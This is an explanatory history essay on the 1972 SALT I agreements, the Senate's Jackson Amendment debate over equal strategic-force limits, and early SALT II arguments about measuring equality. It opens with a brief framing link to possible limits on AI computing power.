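# The US demand for numerical equality in arms control, from the Jackson Amendment to the test ban defeat, and its bearing on AI compute caps

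## How the United States approves an arms agreement, and what SALT I allowed each side

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, were negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union over how many long-range nuclear weapons each could keep. The first round, SALT I, ended in Moscow on 26 May 1972, when President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two documents. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty set the same limits on missile defences for both countries. The Interim Agreement limited the missiles themselves for five years, but allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States, both on land and at sea.

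When Congress approved the Interim Agreement, it asked the President to seek a later treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. Congress would face a similar issue if the United States and China ever negotiated limits on the computing power used for artificial intelligence (AI), where the United States has been ahead. It would have to decide whether to accept an equal ceiling, and its answer might change as the lead shrank.

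### Two thirds of the Senate

The Constitution lets the President make treaties "by and with the Advice and Consent of the Senate", if two thirds of the senators present concur. In American usage, "treaty" means only an agreement that goes through this vote, whereas international lawyers use the word for any binding agreement between states. Treaties in the American sense account for less than 7 percent of US international agreements since the Second World War era, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)*.

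Executive branch officials negotiate and sign the treaty, and the President sends it to the Senate, where it goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations. After hearings, the committee can report the treaty to the full Senate with a favourable recommendation, an unfavourable one or none at all. The committee can also take no action, but the treaty does not then lapse at the end of a two-year Congress, as a bill would. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that treaties stay with the Senate until it disposes of them or agrees to send them back.

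The "advice" in "advice and consent" mostly comes at the end. Presidents since George Washington's early years have not formally asked for it during negotiations, so the Senate gives it by attaching conditions to its consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022) sorts these by their effect:

- An amendment changes the words of the treaty. The President cannot then ratify what his negotiators signed; he has to reopen talks and get the other government to accept the new text.
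- A reservation leaves the words alone but changes what the United States is legally bound to do. When the Senate consented to a treaty restricting incendiary weapons, for instance, it reserved the right to use them where they would reduce civilian casualties.
- An understanding states how the United States reads a term, without altering the treaty's legal effect.
- A declaration gives the Senate's opinion on a matter of policy that the treaty raises.

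The Senate can also require the President to certify facts, write reports or consult particular committees. It adopts each of these conditions by simple majority. Only the final vote, on a "resolution of ratification" that contains all the adopted conditions, needs two thirds of the senators present and voting.

If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, so 34 senators can defeat it. If only 90 vote, it needs 60, and 31 can defeat it. With all senators voting, a President whose party holds 55 seats needs at least 12 votes from the other party. Conditions need only a simple majority, so opponents who cannot find 34 votes against a treaty may still find 51 for a reservation that spoils it, including some from senators who plan to vote for the treaty. The President, not the Senate, ratifies the treaty, and can decline to do so after a favourable vote if the conditions are unacceptable.

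### Section 33 and the joint resolution

Few international agreements go through the Senate as treaties, but a federal statute bars a President from agreeing to a missile limit on his own authority. Section 33 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, now section 2573 of Title 22 of the United States Code, forbids action under any law that would oblige the country to limit its forces, unless the limit is made by treaty or authorized by "further affirmative legislation", meaning a new law.

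The wording has changed since SALT I. govinfo's *Title 22*, the official text, reproduces the version in force in 1972, which covered any obligation "to disarm or to reduce or to limit the Armed Forces or armaments". Congress narrowed it in 1994 to limits made "in a militarily significant manner". (Whether AI chips would count as "armaments" at all is a separate problem.)

Nixon therefore needed Congress to vote on both Moscow agreements, and he used a different route for each. The ABM Treaty, which had no end date, went to the Senate alone for a two-thirds vote. The Interim Agreement went to both houses as a joint resolution, which passes by simple majority in each house and becomes law with the President's signature. Lawyers call an agreement approved this way a congressional-executive agreement.

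Secretary of State William Rogers explained the split in the letter submitting both texts to Nixon on 10 June (State Department, 1972). He wrote that the Interim Agreement was "limited in scope and time", a stopgap until the two sides could negotiate a fuller treaty on offensive weapons. He did not mention section 33, which required Congress to vote but left open the choice between treaty and legislation that he was explaining.

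The joint resolution needed fewer Senate votes than a treaty but also required approval by the House. Like a bill, it could be amended, and Senator Henry Jackson of Washington used an amendment to attach his objection to the unequal numbers. Nixon signed the resolution on 30 September 1972. In his *Remarks on Signing a Joint Resolution Approving the Interim Agreement* (1972), he called the occasion "the signing of the executive agreement", although both houses had voted on it. The Interim Agreement, which could not enter into force without the ABM Treaty, took effect alongside it on 3 October.

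### What the Interim Agreement counted

The negotiators defined an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) as a land-based missile that could fly farther than the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is fired from a tube in a submarine. The agreement limited the launchers, meaning the silos and tubes, and not the missiles inside them.

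SALT I counted launchers rather than warheads because each government was to check the other by "national technical means", which chiefly meant satellites. A satellite can photograph a silo or a submarine in port, but it cannot count the warheads inside a missile's nose. This limitation had become important by 1972 because the United States was fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The Poseidon, an American SLBM, could carry ten warheads, but its launcher counted as one, the same as a launcher for a single-warhead missile.

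Launcher counts also left out throw-weight, the weight a missile can deliver towards its targets, including warheads and guidance. A missile with more throw-weight can carry larger warheads or more of them. Soviet missiles were generally much bigger than American ones. The largest, the SS-9, belonged to a class called heavy missiles, which the United States did not match.

The table gives the limits. The submarine figures come from the protocol to the agreement, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America* (1972). The agreement contains no ICBM totals because it simply stopped the construction of new launchers. The ICBM figures in the table are the State Department's count of what each side had or was building on the day of signature, and the Soviet figure is an American estimate.

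| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers under the freeze | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| SLBM launchers allowed without giving anything up | 656 | 740 |
| SLBM launchers allowed if older launchers go | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

The third row reflects a rule that each side could build above its base level of SLBMs only by dismantling an equal number of older launchers. The United States could go from 656 to 710 by giving up 54 old ICBMs, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950 by giving up 210 old launchers on land or at sea. Adding 710 to 1,054 therefore overstates the American total, which would be 1,710 whichever mix the United States chose. The Soviet total was about 2,358, which is roughly 650 launchers, or 38 percent, higher.

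The protocol both governments signed limits the United States to 710 SLBMs, but other sources give different figures. The Pentagon's official history of the period, *SALT II*, gives 744. White House briefing notes from 1972 describe an American option of three more submarines and 48 more missiles, while the protocol allows 54. The 48 probably comes from three boats with 16 tubes each, the same number as on the 41 boats already at sea.

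Within these totals, both sides could modernize and replace their missiles. The State Department pointed out to Nixon that the agreement did not stop the United States from converting its launchers to two MIRV-carrying missiles, the land-based Minuteman III and the Poseidon. The main qualitative restriction was on size. Neither side could convert a launcher for a light or old ICBM into one for a modern heavy ICBM, and silos could grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent. These limits kept the Soviet Union from adding SS-9s, but the two delegations never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The Americans announced their own definition, a missile significantly larger in volume than the largest light ICBM then in service, and said they expected the Soviet side to take account of it.

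The ABM Treaty was simpler and set identical limits. Each country could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with no more than 100 interceptor missiles in each. The two countries' existing programs differed, however. The Soviet Union already had a system around Moscow and had started nothing at a missile field. The United States was building at a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, had started nothing in Washington, and had to abandon a second missile-field site under construction in Montana. A 1974 protocol, which the White House (1974) sent to the Senate for its consent, reduced each side to one area with 100 launchers. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

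### What it left out

The Interim Agreement did not limit heavy bombers, warheads, MIRVs or missile accuracy. It also did not limit ICBMs on mobile launchers. The United States had wanted to ban these because they would be hard to verify, and when the Soviet side refused, the American delegation declared that it would regard their deployment as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. According to the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America* (2021), the two governments saw the agreement as a "holding action" while they negotiated a more complete one.

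SALT I left out bombers because the two sides disagreed about what counts as a strategic weapon. The Soviet delegation wanted to include everything that could deliver a nuclear weapon onto Soviet soil, including American tactical aircraft based in Europe, known as forward-based systems. It wanted to exclude its own medium-range missiles, which could hit Western Europe but not the United States. Washington replied that the aircraft were there to defend allies. The negotiators could not agree on a definition, so they kept to missiles.

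The Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said his country's higher submarine ceiling "only partially compensates" for an American advantage, since the United States had submarine bases abroad and NATO allies with missile submarines of their own. He also claimed a Soviet right to build more submarines if those allies did. The American negotiator, Gerard Smith, rejected the argument in writing, and rejected it again when Semenov repeated it on the day of signature.

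### Why the administration called the numbers fair

The administration set out its case in *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), talking points from the office of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. The notes predicted that critics would say the agreement "ratifies not parity but Soviet superiority", and advised officials to compare it with what would happen without an agreement, not with an ideal one.

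On that comparison, the United States was giving up very little. It had no plans to build more land-based missiles, and its next submarine, ULMS (later Trident), could not be ready before 1978 even with maximum effort. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year. At that rate, by the notes' estimate, it could have 80 to 85 modern boats and more than 1,000 SLBMs in five years. The agreement limited it to 62 boats and 950 SLBMs. The value of that limit depends on what Moscow would otherwise have built, which nobody in Washington knew. According to the notes, though, the Soviets may never have intended to build more ICBMs than they already had.

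The United States also led in everything the agreement did not count. According to the notes, it had about 450 B-52 bombers against about 190 Soviet heavy bombers. Adding those to the missile launchers gives about 2,160 for the United States and 2,550 for the Soviet Union, which narrows the Soviet lead to about 390. The American advantage in warheads did more to offset that lead. The Minuteman III programme alone was to raise the number of warheads on American land-based missiles from about 1,100 to about 2,100, with no new silos, and the Poseidon missile gave the submarine force a large advantage as well. American submarines were also quieter and, because of their forward bases, could keep more missiles within range of their targets.

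Officials made these arguments while preparing to win support for an agreement, but the Pentagon's historians, writing long afterwards, explain the numbers in much the same way. They say the Soviet Union got more launchers and throw-weight to compensate for the American lead in warheads, MIRVs and accuracy.

According to the Department of Defense history, the Joint Chiefs of Staff went along with SALT on the basis of continued research and development on new offensive systems. The briefing notes also include a request for strong congressional support for ULMS and a new bomber, the B-1.

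Kissinger's staff knew that the American lead was temporary. They expected critics to say that the Soviet Union could catch up in MIRVs while the United States could not catch up in missile numbers. Within a year of the signing, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*, Nixon's advisers heard that the Soviet Union was testing three new ICBMs. It had not yet tested a MIRV, but intelligence officials thought such tests were likely and expected the first to be on the new missile in the SS-9 class.

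## The Jackson Amendment of 1972

Henry Jackson, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, wanted Congress to declare, in the joint resolution approving the Interim Agreement, that the next agreement would have to be different. He did not try to block the Interim Agreement itself. Forty-three senators joined him as sponsors, including Hugh Scott, the Republican leader, and the Senate argued about the proposal for several weeks. On 14 September 1972 it voted 76 to 15 for cloture, which limits each senator to one more hour of debate. The Congressional Record (1972) for that day contains the amendment, the attempts to rewrite it and the arguments on both sides.

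### The operative clause

In the amendment's most important provision, Congress "urges and requests the President to seek a future treaty" that would not limit the United States to "levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior to the ..." set for the Soviet Union.

The joint resolution became law, but the amendment only "urges and requests", so Nixon could have negotiated another unequal agreement without breaking the law. J. William Fulbright of Arkansas, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and led the opposition, told the Senate that its votes that day were "not binding upon anybody". Ernest Hollings of South Carolina, who supported the amendment, wished it had the force of law but conceded that it was only advisory. The amendment mattered in practice because it showed both governments what votes to expect on the next treaty, which 34 senators could defeat.

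The amendment applied only to a future treaty and left the Interim Agreement unchanged, which some of Jackson's allies thought was not enough. Hollings and James Allen of Alabama backed the amendment but announced that they would still vote against the agreement. Hollings said that by adopting the amendment, the Senate had agreed that the agreement was bad.

The word "inferior" rules out limits for the United States that are lower than the Soviet ones, but not higher ones. A treaty allowing each side 2,000 launchers would meet the request, and so would one allowing the Americans 2,000 and the Soviets 1,500. The wording permits this advantage even though Jackson described his aim as equal limits and the clause cites the equality of the ABM Treaty as a principle.

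The clause also compares the limits a treaty sets, not the forces each side actually has. Sam Ervin of North Carolina said the United States did not need equal numbers of intercontinental weapons but ought to have the right to them if it wanted them. On that reading, the country could accept a common ceiling and stay below it.

The most contested word in the amendment was "intercontinental". Jackson used it to cover ICBMs, SLBMs and long-range bombers, taking throw-weight into account. His definition excluded forward-based systems, the American aircraft in Europe and on carriers that could also reach Soviet territory, which the Soviet delegation had tried to count during SALT I.

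In another passage, Congress supported the administration's stated position that the country's "supreme national interests" could be in jeopardy if five years passed without a fuller agreement and the survival of the American deterrent came under threat. The ABM Treaty used the same phrase for the grounds on which a party could withdraw. Congress also combined its request for equal limits with a request for new weapons, and said that the success of arms agreements depended on a vigorous programme of weapons research and modernization.

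Jackson accepted two small changes on the floor. His draft referred to a programme "leading to" a prudent strategic posture, and Jacob Javits of New York objected that this implied the country did not already have one. The phrase became "as required by". Alan Cranston of California added "under present world conditions" to express the hope that the programme would some day be unnecessary.

### Why Jackson would not trade numbers for technology

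The administration had defended the Interim Agreement by pointing to everything it did not count, above all the American lead in MIRVs. Jackson was willing to live with that trade for five years. His objection to making it permanent, as the Congressional Record gives it, went roughly like this:

1. The United States was ahead in warheads because it had mastered MIRVs first. Nothing in the agreement stopped the Soviet Union from developing its own.
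2. In the past the Soviets had always managed to match American technology when they thought it important enough.
3. The Soviet advantage in launchers, by contrast, would be written into the treaty. It would last as long as the treaty did, whatever happened in the laboratories.
4. A treaty could not fix this by limiting quality too, because neither side could verify the other's accuracy, reliability or number of warheads per missile.
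5. So a long-term treaty should set equal limits on the things that could be counted.

He concluded that the United States must not rest its security on "an ephemeral advantage" while the Soviets rested theirs on permanent ones.

The Soviet advantage in throw-weight, the total payload a country's missiles can lift, strengthened the argument. Senator Clifford Hansen of Wyoming put that advantage at four or five to one and called throw-weight the best long-term measure of how many warheads a force could carry. If the Soviets kept their bigger missiles and acquired MIRVs, which let one missile strike several targets, they would overtake the United States in warheads.

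Hollings made the same case by comparing the agreement to a contract. A contract covers only what the parties put into it, he said, and the American advantages were "not a part of the contract". He also foresaw a problem in the next round of talks. If American bombers were the compensation for Soviet missiles, American negotiators would have to insist on superiority in bombers as soon as bombers came up. To support the claim that Soviet technology would catch up, he listed earlier American assurances that had proved wrong, from the atomic bomb through the hydrogen bomb and Sputnik to the nuclear submarine.

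The administration had already given nearly the opposite account of the same facts. John Cooper of Kentucky read the Senate a passage from Kissinger's White House briefing of 15 June. Kissinger said that the Soviet Union had shown it competed best in sheer numbers. Because the agreement limited numbers, he said, it confined the competition to technology, where the United States had the advantage. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird had told the Foreign Relations Committee that American technology was 18 to 24 months ahead and that the country would maintain its superiority.

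Kissinger and Jackson agreed that the United States was ahead and that the Soviets would probably build MIRVs. But Kissinger saw a lead as something a country renews by moving on to the next invention, while Jackson saw it as something that shrinks over time. They could both be right, because Kissinger promised only that the two-to-one lead in warheads would hold during the Interim Agreement, even if Soviet MIRVs appeared, and Jackson was talking about a treaty with no end date.

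Jackson presented equality as a way to get fewer weapons. He called the amendment a "golden opportunity" for the Soviets to stop at American levels by halting submarine construction short of the 62 boats they were allowed and dismantling some ICBMs, many of which were obsolete. But the text did not specify how the two sides were to become equal, so the Soviets could reduce their forces or the Americans could increase theirs.

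### The argument for overall equality

Almost nobody in the debate opposed equality as such. The opponents objected to Jackson's way of measuring it.

Fulbright offered a substitute for the whole amendment. Under it, negotiations should aim at "overall equality, parity, and sufficiency" and weigh the quality of each side's weapons as well as their number. He said that the Soviets had more ICBMs but the United States had more strategic weapons overall, and that the country should seek in future what it already had.

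This reflected a view that numbers stop mattering once each side can destroy the other. Fulbright cited estimates that Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, had given Congress in 1968. According to these, 200 to 400 megatons of delivered explosive power would destroy 72 to 76 percent of Soviet industry, and 1,600 megatons would destroy only 77 percent. Each country's arsenal was heading for around 4,000 megatons. Because the ABM Treaty ruled out any effective defence, Fulbright thought it absurd to worry about 1,618 Soviet missiles against 1,054 American ones.

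Ervin replied that the United States had the greatest navy on earth before the attack on Pearl Harbor and practically none the day after, so the force that mattered was the one that would survive a first strike. Fulbright answered that no responsible person had ever suggested that a surprise attack could find and sink 40 submarines. Ervin's argument applied better to missiles in silos, which stay in one place, than to submarines.

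Jackson complained that the substitute's terms could justify anything. "Equality", "parity" and "sufficiency" were not synonyms, he said, and Fulbright's supporters had used them during the debate to defend very large Soviet advantages. A count of launchers could at least show whether a treaty met the standard, whereas "overall equality" would depend on how much weight each person gave to accuracy, geography and other factors. Jackson had the stronger argument, although a measure that is easy to apply can still leave out most of what matters.

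Stuart Symington of Missouri, a former Secretary of the Air Force, tried to remove the word "intercontinental" from the amendment. He had visited an overseas base where each pilot was assigned a particular town in the potential enemy's country. He asked why the country was spending billions on such aircraft if they added nothing to deterrence. He also argued that if they did not count because they were vulnerable to a Soviet first strike, then the Minuteman missiles at home should not count either. Frank Church of Idaho compared Jackson's method to a gold scale on which the Americans would place only some of their weapons. Symington predicted that if "intercontinental" stayed in, there would be "no chance whatever" of a meaningful SALT II agreement.

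Jackson answered that only a "trivial" number of aircraft in Europe, perhaps a few tens, could survive an attack and reach targets in the Soviet Union. Most of the nuclear weapons abroad were mines, artillery shells and air-defence warheads. The aircraft also provided non-nuclear defence for allies who would have no seat at a two-sided negotiation. He wanted to leave them to talks between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, which would also cover Soviet medium-range missiles and bombers. Finally, he applied his argument about technology to overseas bases, which the United States could lose, as it had recently lost those in France and Libya.

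Javits and Symington said they would vote for the Jackson amendment if that one word were removed. They accepted its demand for equality but objected to its choice of what to count.

Edmund Muskie of Maine, who chaired the subcommittee on arms control, argued that because the two countries had chosen different weapons, equality had to mean an equal ability to deter. His own amendment called for "overall equality" in nuclear strength and a sufficient American defence. A longer version listed what should count, including warheads, accuracy, throw-weight, reliability, geography and survivability, and allowed inequality in any one of them if the two sides were equal overall. He warned that insisting on precision in individual components would make the talks fail or lead both sides to "build to parity across the whole spectrum of nuclear weapons". He said that under Jackson's rule, SALT I would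 have produced no agreement to vote on.

Jackson asked how anyone could negotiate a treaty that froze "survivability". He also denied wanting a match in every category. When Clifford Case of New Jersey pressed him on this, Jackson said each side should be free to mix its forces as it liked. His supporters were less clear. Ervin said the negotiators should not accept permanent inferiority in any of the three kinds of intercontinental weapon, which was much closer to the rule Muskie was attacking. The amendment's wording allowed either reading. The difference mattered because a single ceiling covering all three would let the United States keep its bombers and do without several hundred extra silos.

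Javits also objected to committing himself in advance, however the forces were counted. He said a vote for the amendment was a personal commitment, and he expected to be in the Senate when the next agreement arrived. He would not promise to seek parity in intercontinental forces for the next five years, "without any regard to even the march of technology". The Soviet posture might change so much that he would want superiority instead. Jackson's argument also started from rapid change, but he concluded that the country should therefore settle on a fixed rule.

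Robert Dole of Kansas, a supporter, brought up the naval conferences of the 1930s. In 1930 Japan accepted a lower ratio of ships than Britain and the United States, partly because its economy was weak. Five years later it demanded complete equality, and it left the talks when the others refused. Dole concluded that arms agreements fail when political will fails. His example also suggests that a government that accepts lower limits under pressure may reject them once the pressure lifts, which lends some support to Jackson's view that unequal limits are a poor foundation for a permanent treaty.

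### What the White House endorsed

Jackson told the Senate that the administration understood and supported his amendment. This was only partly true, because the White House supported the text but not his explanation of it. Jackson had said that the amendment kept European nuclear forces out of the calculation of equality. In a statement of 9 August, reproduced in the Congressional Record, the White House press secretary, Ronald Ziegler, said "The United States does not endorse that elaboration" and that such questions should be left to negotiations.

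Senators disagreed about why the Nixon administration wanted the amendment. John Pastore of Rhode Island, who voted with Jackson, thought the administration knew it had "picked up the short end of the stick" in Moscow but did not want to admit this in public. Muskie thought Nixon was using the amendment to sell the agreement to the right wing of his party. Neither offered evidence of Nixon's motives.

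The negotiators' own views were just as unclear. Ervin said that, judging by testimony to the Armed Services Committee, virtually everyone who had taken part in the talks favoured the amendment. Cranston, who had just spent a week in Moscow talking mostly to American diplomats and journalists, said that the officials who gave him an opinion hoped the Senate would defeat it. Those officials may have spoken more freely than witnesses at a hearing, but Cranston did not name them.

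The amendment's ambiguity won votes. Charles Percy of Illinois would have preferred the words "overall equality", but he found the text "sufficiently subject to interpretation" to support. William Saxbe of Ohio said the amendment could lock the country into equality in one kind of weapon. He voted for it reluctantly, after White House representatives assured him it would not materially affect future talks. Even John Stennis of Mississippi, a co-sponsor, had told the Senate in August that he understood the clause to require a balance of warheads and destructive power as well as launchers, which was not what Jackson said it meant.

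### The votes

| Senate vote, 14 September 1972 | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Fulbright's substitute, "overall equality, parity, and sufficiency" | 38 | 48 |
| Symington's amendment, striking "intercontinental" | 38 | 51 |
| Muskie's amendment, "overall equality" in nuclear strength | 35 | 55 |
| Jackson's amendment, with the two small changes | 56 | 35 |
| The joint resolution, with Jackson's amendment in it | 88 | 2 |

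The first four results come from the Congressional Record, and the fourth also appears in *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824* on Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls. The last is Voteview's figure for the House's companion resolution, into which the Senate had inserted its own text. The House had passed its version without Jackson's language, but it accepted the Senate's text later in September, before Nixon signed.

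Seven of the 56 senators who voted for Jackson's amendment had voted earlier in the day for at least one of the three broader versions. Without those seven, he still had 49 supporters, 15 more than the 34 needed to defeat a treaty in a full Senate. That was a warning to any negotiator, although no one could infer from an advisory vote in 1972 how a senator would vote on a treaty years later.

The lopsided final vote shows that most of Jackson's side was willing to accept five years of unequal numbers. Nearly all of his opponents also voted for the resolution, even though it contained the language they had tried to remove. Rejecting it would have meant rejecting the Interim Agreement.

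### How the predictions turned out

In August 1973, eleven months after the vote, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger announced that the Soviet Union had flight-tested MIRVs. The United States had first done so in 1968, which gave it a five-year lead in testing. The Soviets began deploying the new missiles in the mid-1970s. Jackson had been right that the US advantage was temporary, and the Soviet Union ended it through ordinary weapons development.

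Kissinger's narrower promise also held. Symington had told the Senate that the administration projected about 10,000 American warheads in 1977, against about 4,000 Soviet ones. When the Interim Agreement's term ended that year, the United States still had about twice as many warheads as the Soviet Union. The larger shift came afterwards and followed the path Hansen had described. By the early 1980s, Soviet ICBMs carried more than twice as many warheads as American ones, though the United States stayed well ahead in submarine warheads.

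Jackson said that he wanted equal numbers "taking account of size or throw-weight", but he left throw-weight out of the amendment's text. Equal launcher ceilings could therefore satisfy the amendment without removing the danger he had correctly identified, because the Soviet Union could keep the large missiles on which his forecast depended.

Muskie's prediction is harder to judge, because he was describing what would happen if negotiators insisted on matching individual components, which Jackson said he did not want. The United States did not build up to Soviet launcher numbers. It kept 1,054 ICBMs into the 1980s and never used its allowance of extra submarine launchers. But its strategic warheads increased from 5,700, the figure Hubert Humphrey of Minnesota gave during the debate, to around 10,000 a decade later, while the Soviet total more than tripled.

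Very little of that growth can be blamed on the amendment. Both sides had begun their MIRV programmes before the debate. As Harold Hughes of Iowa pointed out, the Senate had approved money for the Trident submarine two weeks before it voted on Jackson's language, and the B-1 bomber was already in advanced development. The same people supported the demand for equal numbers and the spending on new weapons, so it is hard to say that one caused the other.

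Symington's prediction failed outright. The Soviets did accept ceilings that left out the American aircraft in Europe, at Vladivostok in 1974.

### Jackson and the arms control appointments

In the debate, the senators had argued about the agreement but had mostly not criticized its negotiators. Hollings, who thought Nixon had made a bad bargain, commended the SALT team's dedication. Percy said in the Congressional Record that the negotiators led by Gerard Smith had given the Senate "no reason to question their performance past or future".

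Much of that team was gone within a year. Smith, who had been both chief negotiator and director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, left in January 1973. The administration split his jobs, giving the delegation to the diplomat U. Alexis Johnson and the agency to Fred Iklé, a strategist from the RAND Corporation. Lieutenant General Edward Rowny replaced Lieutenant General Royal Allison, who had represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at SALT I.

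Jackson's part in these departures is less certain. Former officials and later writers have described a purge, in which Jackson demanded the removal of people he held responsible for the unequal numbers and Nixon agreed to keep his support. In most of these accounts, Jackson wanted Rowny to replace Allison. The timing fits, and the successors were more sceptical of SALT than the people they replaced. But there were other reasons for a turnover. Nixon asked for resignations across his administration after the November 1972 election, and he and Kissinger had often bypassed Smith during the talks.

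Jackson had no formal power over most of these posts. The Foreign Relations Committee, on which he did not sit, handled nominations to the agency, and the Joint Chiefs' representative was a military assignment. Any influence he had came from the threat he posed to the next treaty, and a private understanding might have left no written record. The appointments had lasting effects. Rowny stayed on the delegation until 1979, when he retired and opposed the treaty it had negotiated.

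## Choosing what to count, from SALT I to Vladivostok

The second round of talks, SALT II, opened in Geneva on 21 November 1972, about ten weeks after the Senate adopted Jackson's amendment. Congress had asked for limits no lower than the Soviet Union's, but it had not settled how to measure the two forces. The choice mattered because their arsenals differed so much that each country led by some measures.

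Kissinger raised the problem with his colleagues early in 1973. "The real question is, how do we define equality," he said, and the Department of Defense history records four possible answers that he gave:

1. Equality in first-strike capability, meaning what each side could destroy by attacking first.
2. Equality in second-strike capability, meaning what each side could still do after absorbing an attack.
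3. Equality in the numbers of launchers and re-entry vehicles (warheads).
4. Equality in assured destruction, meaning the ability to devastate the other country whatever it did first.

The two countries were already equal by the fourth definition. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, expected them to stay that way, according to September 1974 minutes published by the Office of the Historian. The first definition worried Pentagon officials, who thought the Soviet Union might eventually be able to destroy most American missiles in their silos. Kissinger's third definition combined two counts that favoured different countries.

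### Scoring the forces of 1974

On 7 October 1974, Kissinger described both arsenals to the new President, Gerald Ford. The United States had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs and about 50 older ones, 656 submarine missiles and about 450 B-52 bombers, according to the minutes published by the Office of the Historian. Kissinger said the Soviet Union would probably keep 1,400 ICBMs, 950 submarine missiles and 150 bombers under the Interim Agreement. The Soviet launcher total below is therefore a projection, as are the Soviet throw-weight figures, which Schlesinger supplied at the same meeting.

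| Unit | United States | Soviet Union | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers, counting missiles and heavy bombers | about 2,160 | about 2,500 | Soviet Union |
| Warheads and bombs | more | fewer | United States |
| Missile throw-weight | about 4.5 million pounds | 10 to 12.5 million pounds | Soviet Union |
| Heavy bombers | about 450 | about 150 | United States |

The minutes give no warhead totals for 1974, but Colby told Ford that the Soviets had fewer weapons than the United States. The Soviet Union was still testing its MIRVs, while the United States had 496 Poseidon submarine missiles that could carry ten warheads each. The Navy did not load them fully, but by a rough calculation, even five warheads apiece would have made 2,480, about one for every missile and bomber in the projected Soviet force.

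On throw-weight the Soviet lead was more than two to one, largely because of about 300 heavy missiles. Schlesinger said each could lift eight times as much as a Minuteman, in which case the 300 together matched 2,400 Minutemen, and the United States had 1,000. (Other figures from the same period suggest a ratio nearer six, which would still put the Soviet heavy missiles well ahead of the entire Minuteman force.)

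The United States had three times as many bombers as the Soviet Union, and Kissinger called the Soviet bombers obsolete. But the Soviet Union had nearly 10,000 anti-aircraft missile launchers, so an American bomber was less likely than a missile to reach its target.

After choosing a unit, the governments still had to decide which weapons to include. The CIA expected the Soviet Union to overtake the United States in missile warheads by 1980. If the count also included weapons carried by bombers, the United States would stay ahead well beyond that year.

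The choice of unit also determined which side would have to disarm. One option presented to Ford was an equal limit of 6 million pounds of missile throw-weight. Kissinger told him it would have essentially no effect on the United States, because American missiles totaled only 4.5 million pounds. The Soviet Union would have had to redesign its force. If it put its whole allowance into its new medium-sized missiles, the SS-17 and SS-19, it could have had about 850 of them, but no heavy or submarine-launched missiles.

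Kissinger had already tried a narrower version in Moscow that March, proposing equal throw-weight for ICBMs with MIRVs and no restriction on submarine missiles with MIRVs. Brezhnev complained that the Americans wanted to restrain the technology the Soviets were good at and leave their own strengths alone. The complaint was fair, though Soviet proposals were just as selective.

### Equal aggregates in the negotiating instructions

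The Verification Panel, a committee of senior officials that Kissinger chaired, worked out the first American position in the autumn of 1972. It agreed on equal aggregates, meaning that both countries would have the same ceiling on their combined total of ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers. Each country could choose its own mix. This was the more flexible reading of Jackson's amendment, which he had given when other senators pressed him.

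The panel still had to choose the number:

- At 2,500, roughly the Soviet level, an agreement would be easy to negotiate. But the United States would have to build up to match it, and Kissinger doubted that Congress would pay.
- At 2,200, roughly the American level, the Soviets would have to make cuts, and he doubted that they would agree.
- At about 1,500, both sides would have to make deep cuts. Kissinger liked the likely effect on the strategic balance, but the panel thought this option needed more work.

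On 18 November 1972 Nixon instructed the delegation to seek "essential equivalence in central strategic systems", with equality in ICBM numbers and overall throw-weight. New instructions in March 1973 repeated the demand for equal ICBM numbers and throw-weight. In May the administration proposed a common ceiling of 2,350 delivery vehicles and a freeze on MIRVs for land-based missiles.

The May instructions caused a quarrel with the Pentagon because they would have let the Soviet Union keep up to 313 heavy missiles while the United States had none, and would have allowed a freeze on MIRVs before Moscow accepted equal totals. William Clements, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, and Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted equal totals first and an equal right to 313 heavy missiles. Kissinger told Nixon that Clements was "stupid but well meaning" on SALT. Moorer wrote that equal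 totals, even at 2,500, were much more important than avoiding a high ceiling by accepting a Soviet advantage in launchers.

The two sides used "essential equivalence" to mean different things. Clements defined it as equal aggregates plus equal rights to ICBMs and heavy missiles. Schlesinger, who became Secretary of Defense that July, used it for a rough overall balance that had to include throw-weight. By 1974 the Soviets had adopted the phrase too. Kissinger drew laughter at the October meeting when he said their generals had been "yelling about essential equivalence" while he was in the Crimea.

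Kissinger was more interested in offsetting asymmetries, in which each side accepts a lower number in one category in return for a higher number in another. In May 1973 he favoured banning MIRVs on all land-based missiles, except for the 350 the United States had already deployed. The Soviets would have had none, though they could have kept a lead in total launchers. The plan depended on Moscow giving up MIRVs before it had any, which was no longer possible after the first successful Soviet test that August.

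### Schlesinger's case for throw-weight

Schlesinger had worked on nuclear strategy at RAND before entering government. He judged an arms agreement by its effect on stability, meaning whether it made a first strike more or less tempting, and he thought throw-weight mattered most to stability.

His argument started from the Minuteman silos. A missile with several accurate warheads can destroy several silos, so the side that strikes first can destroy more missiles than it uses. Greater throw-weight added to the danger, since a larger warhead can miss by more and still destroy its target. Schlesinger told Ford that if Soviet warheads could land within a quarter of a nautical mile, a large attack would leave only about 100 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

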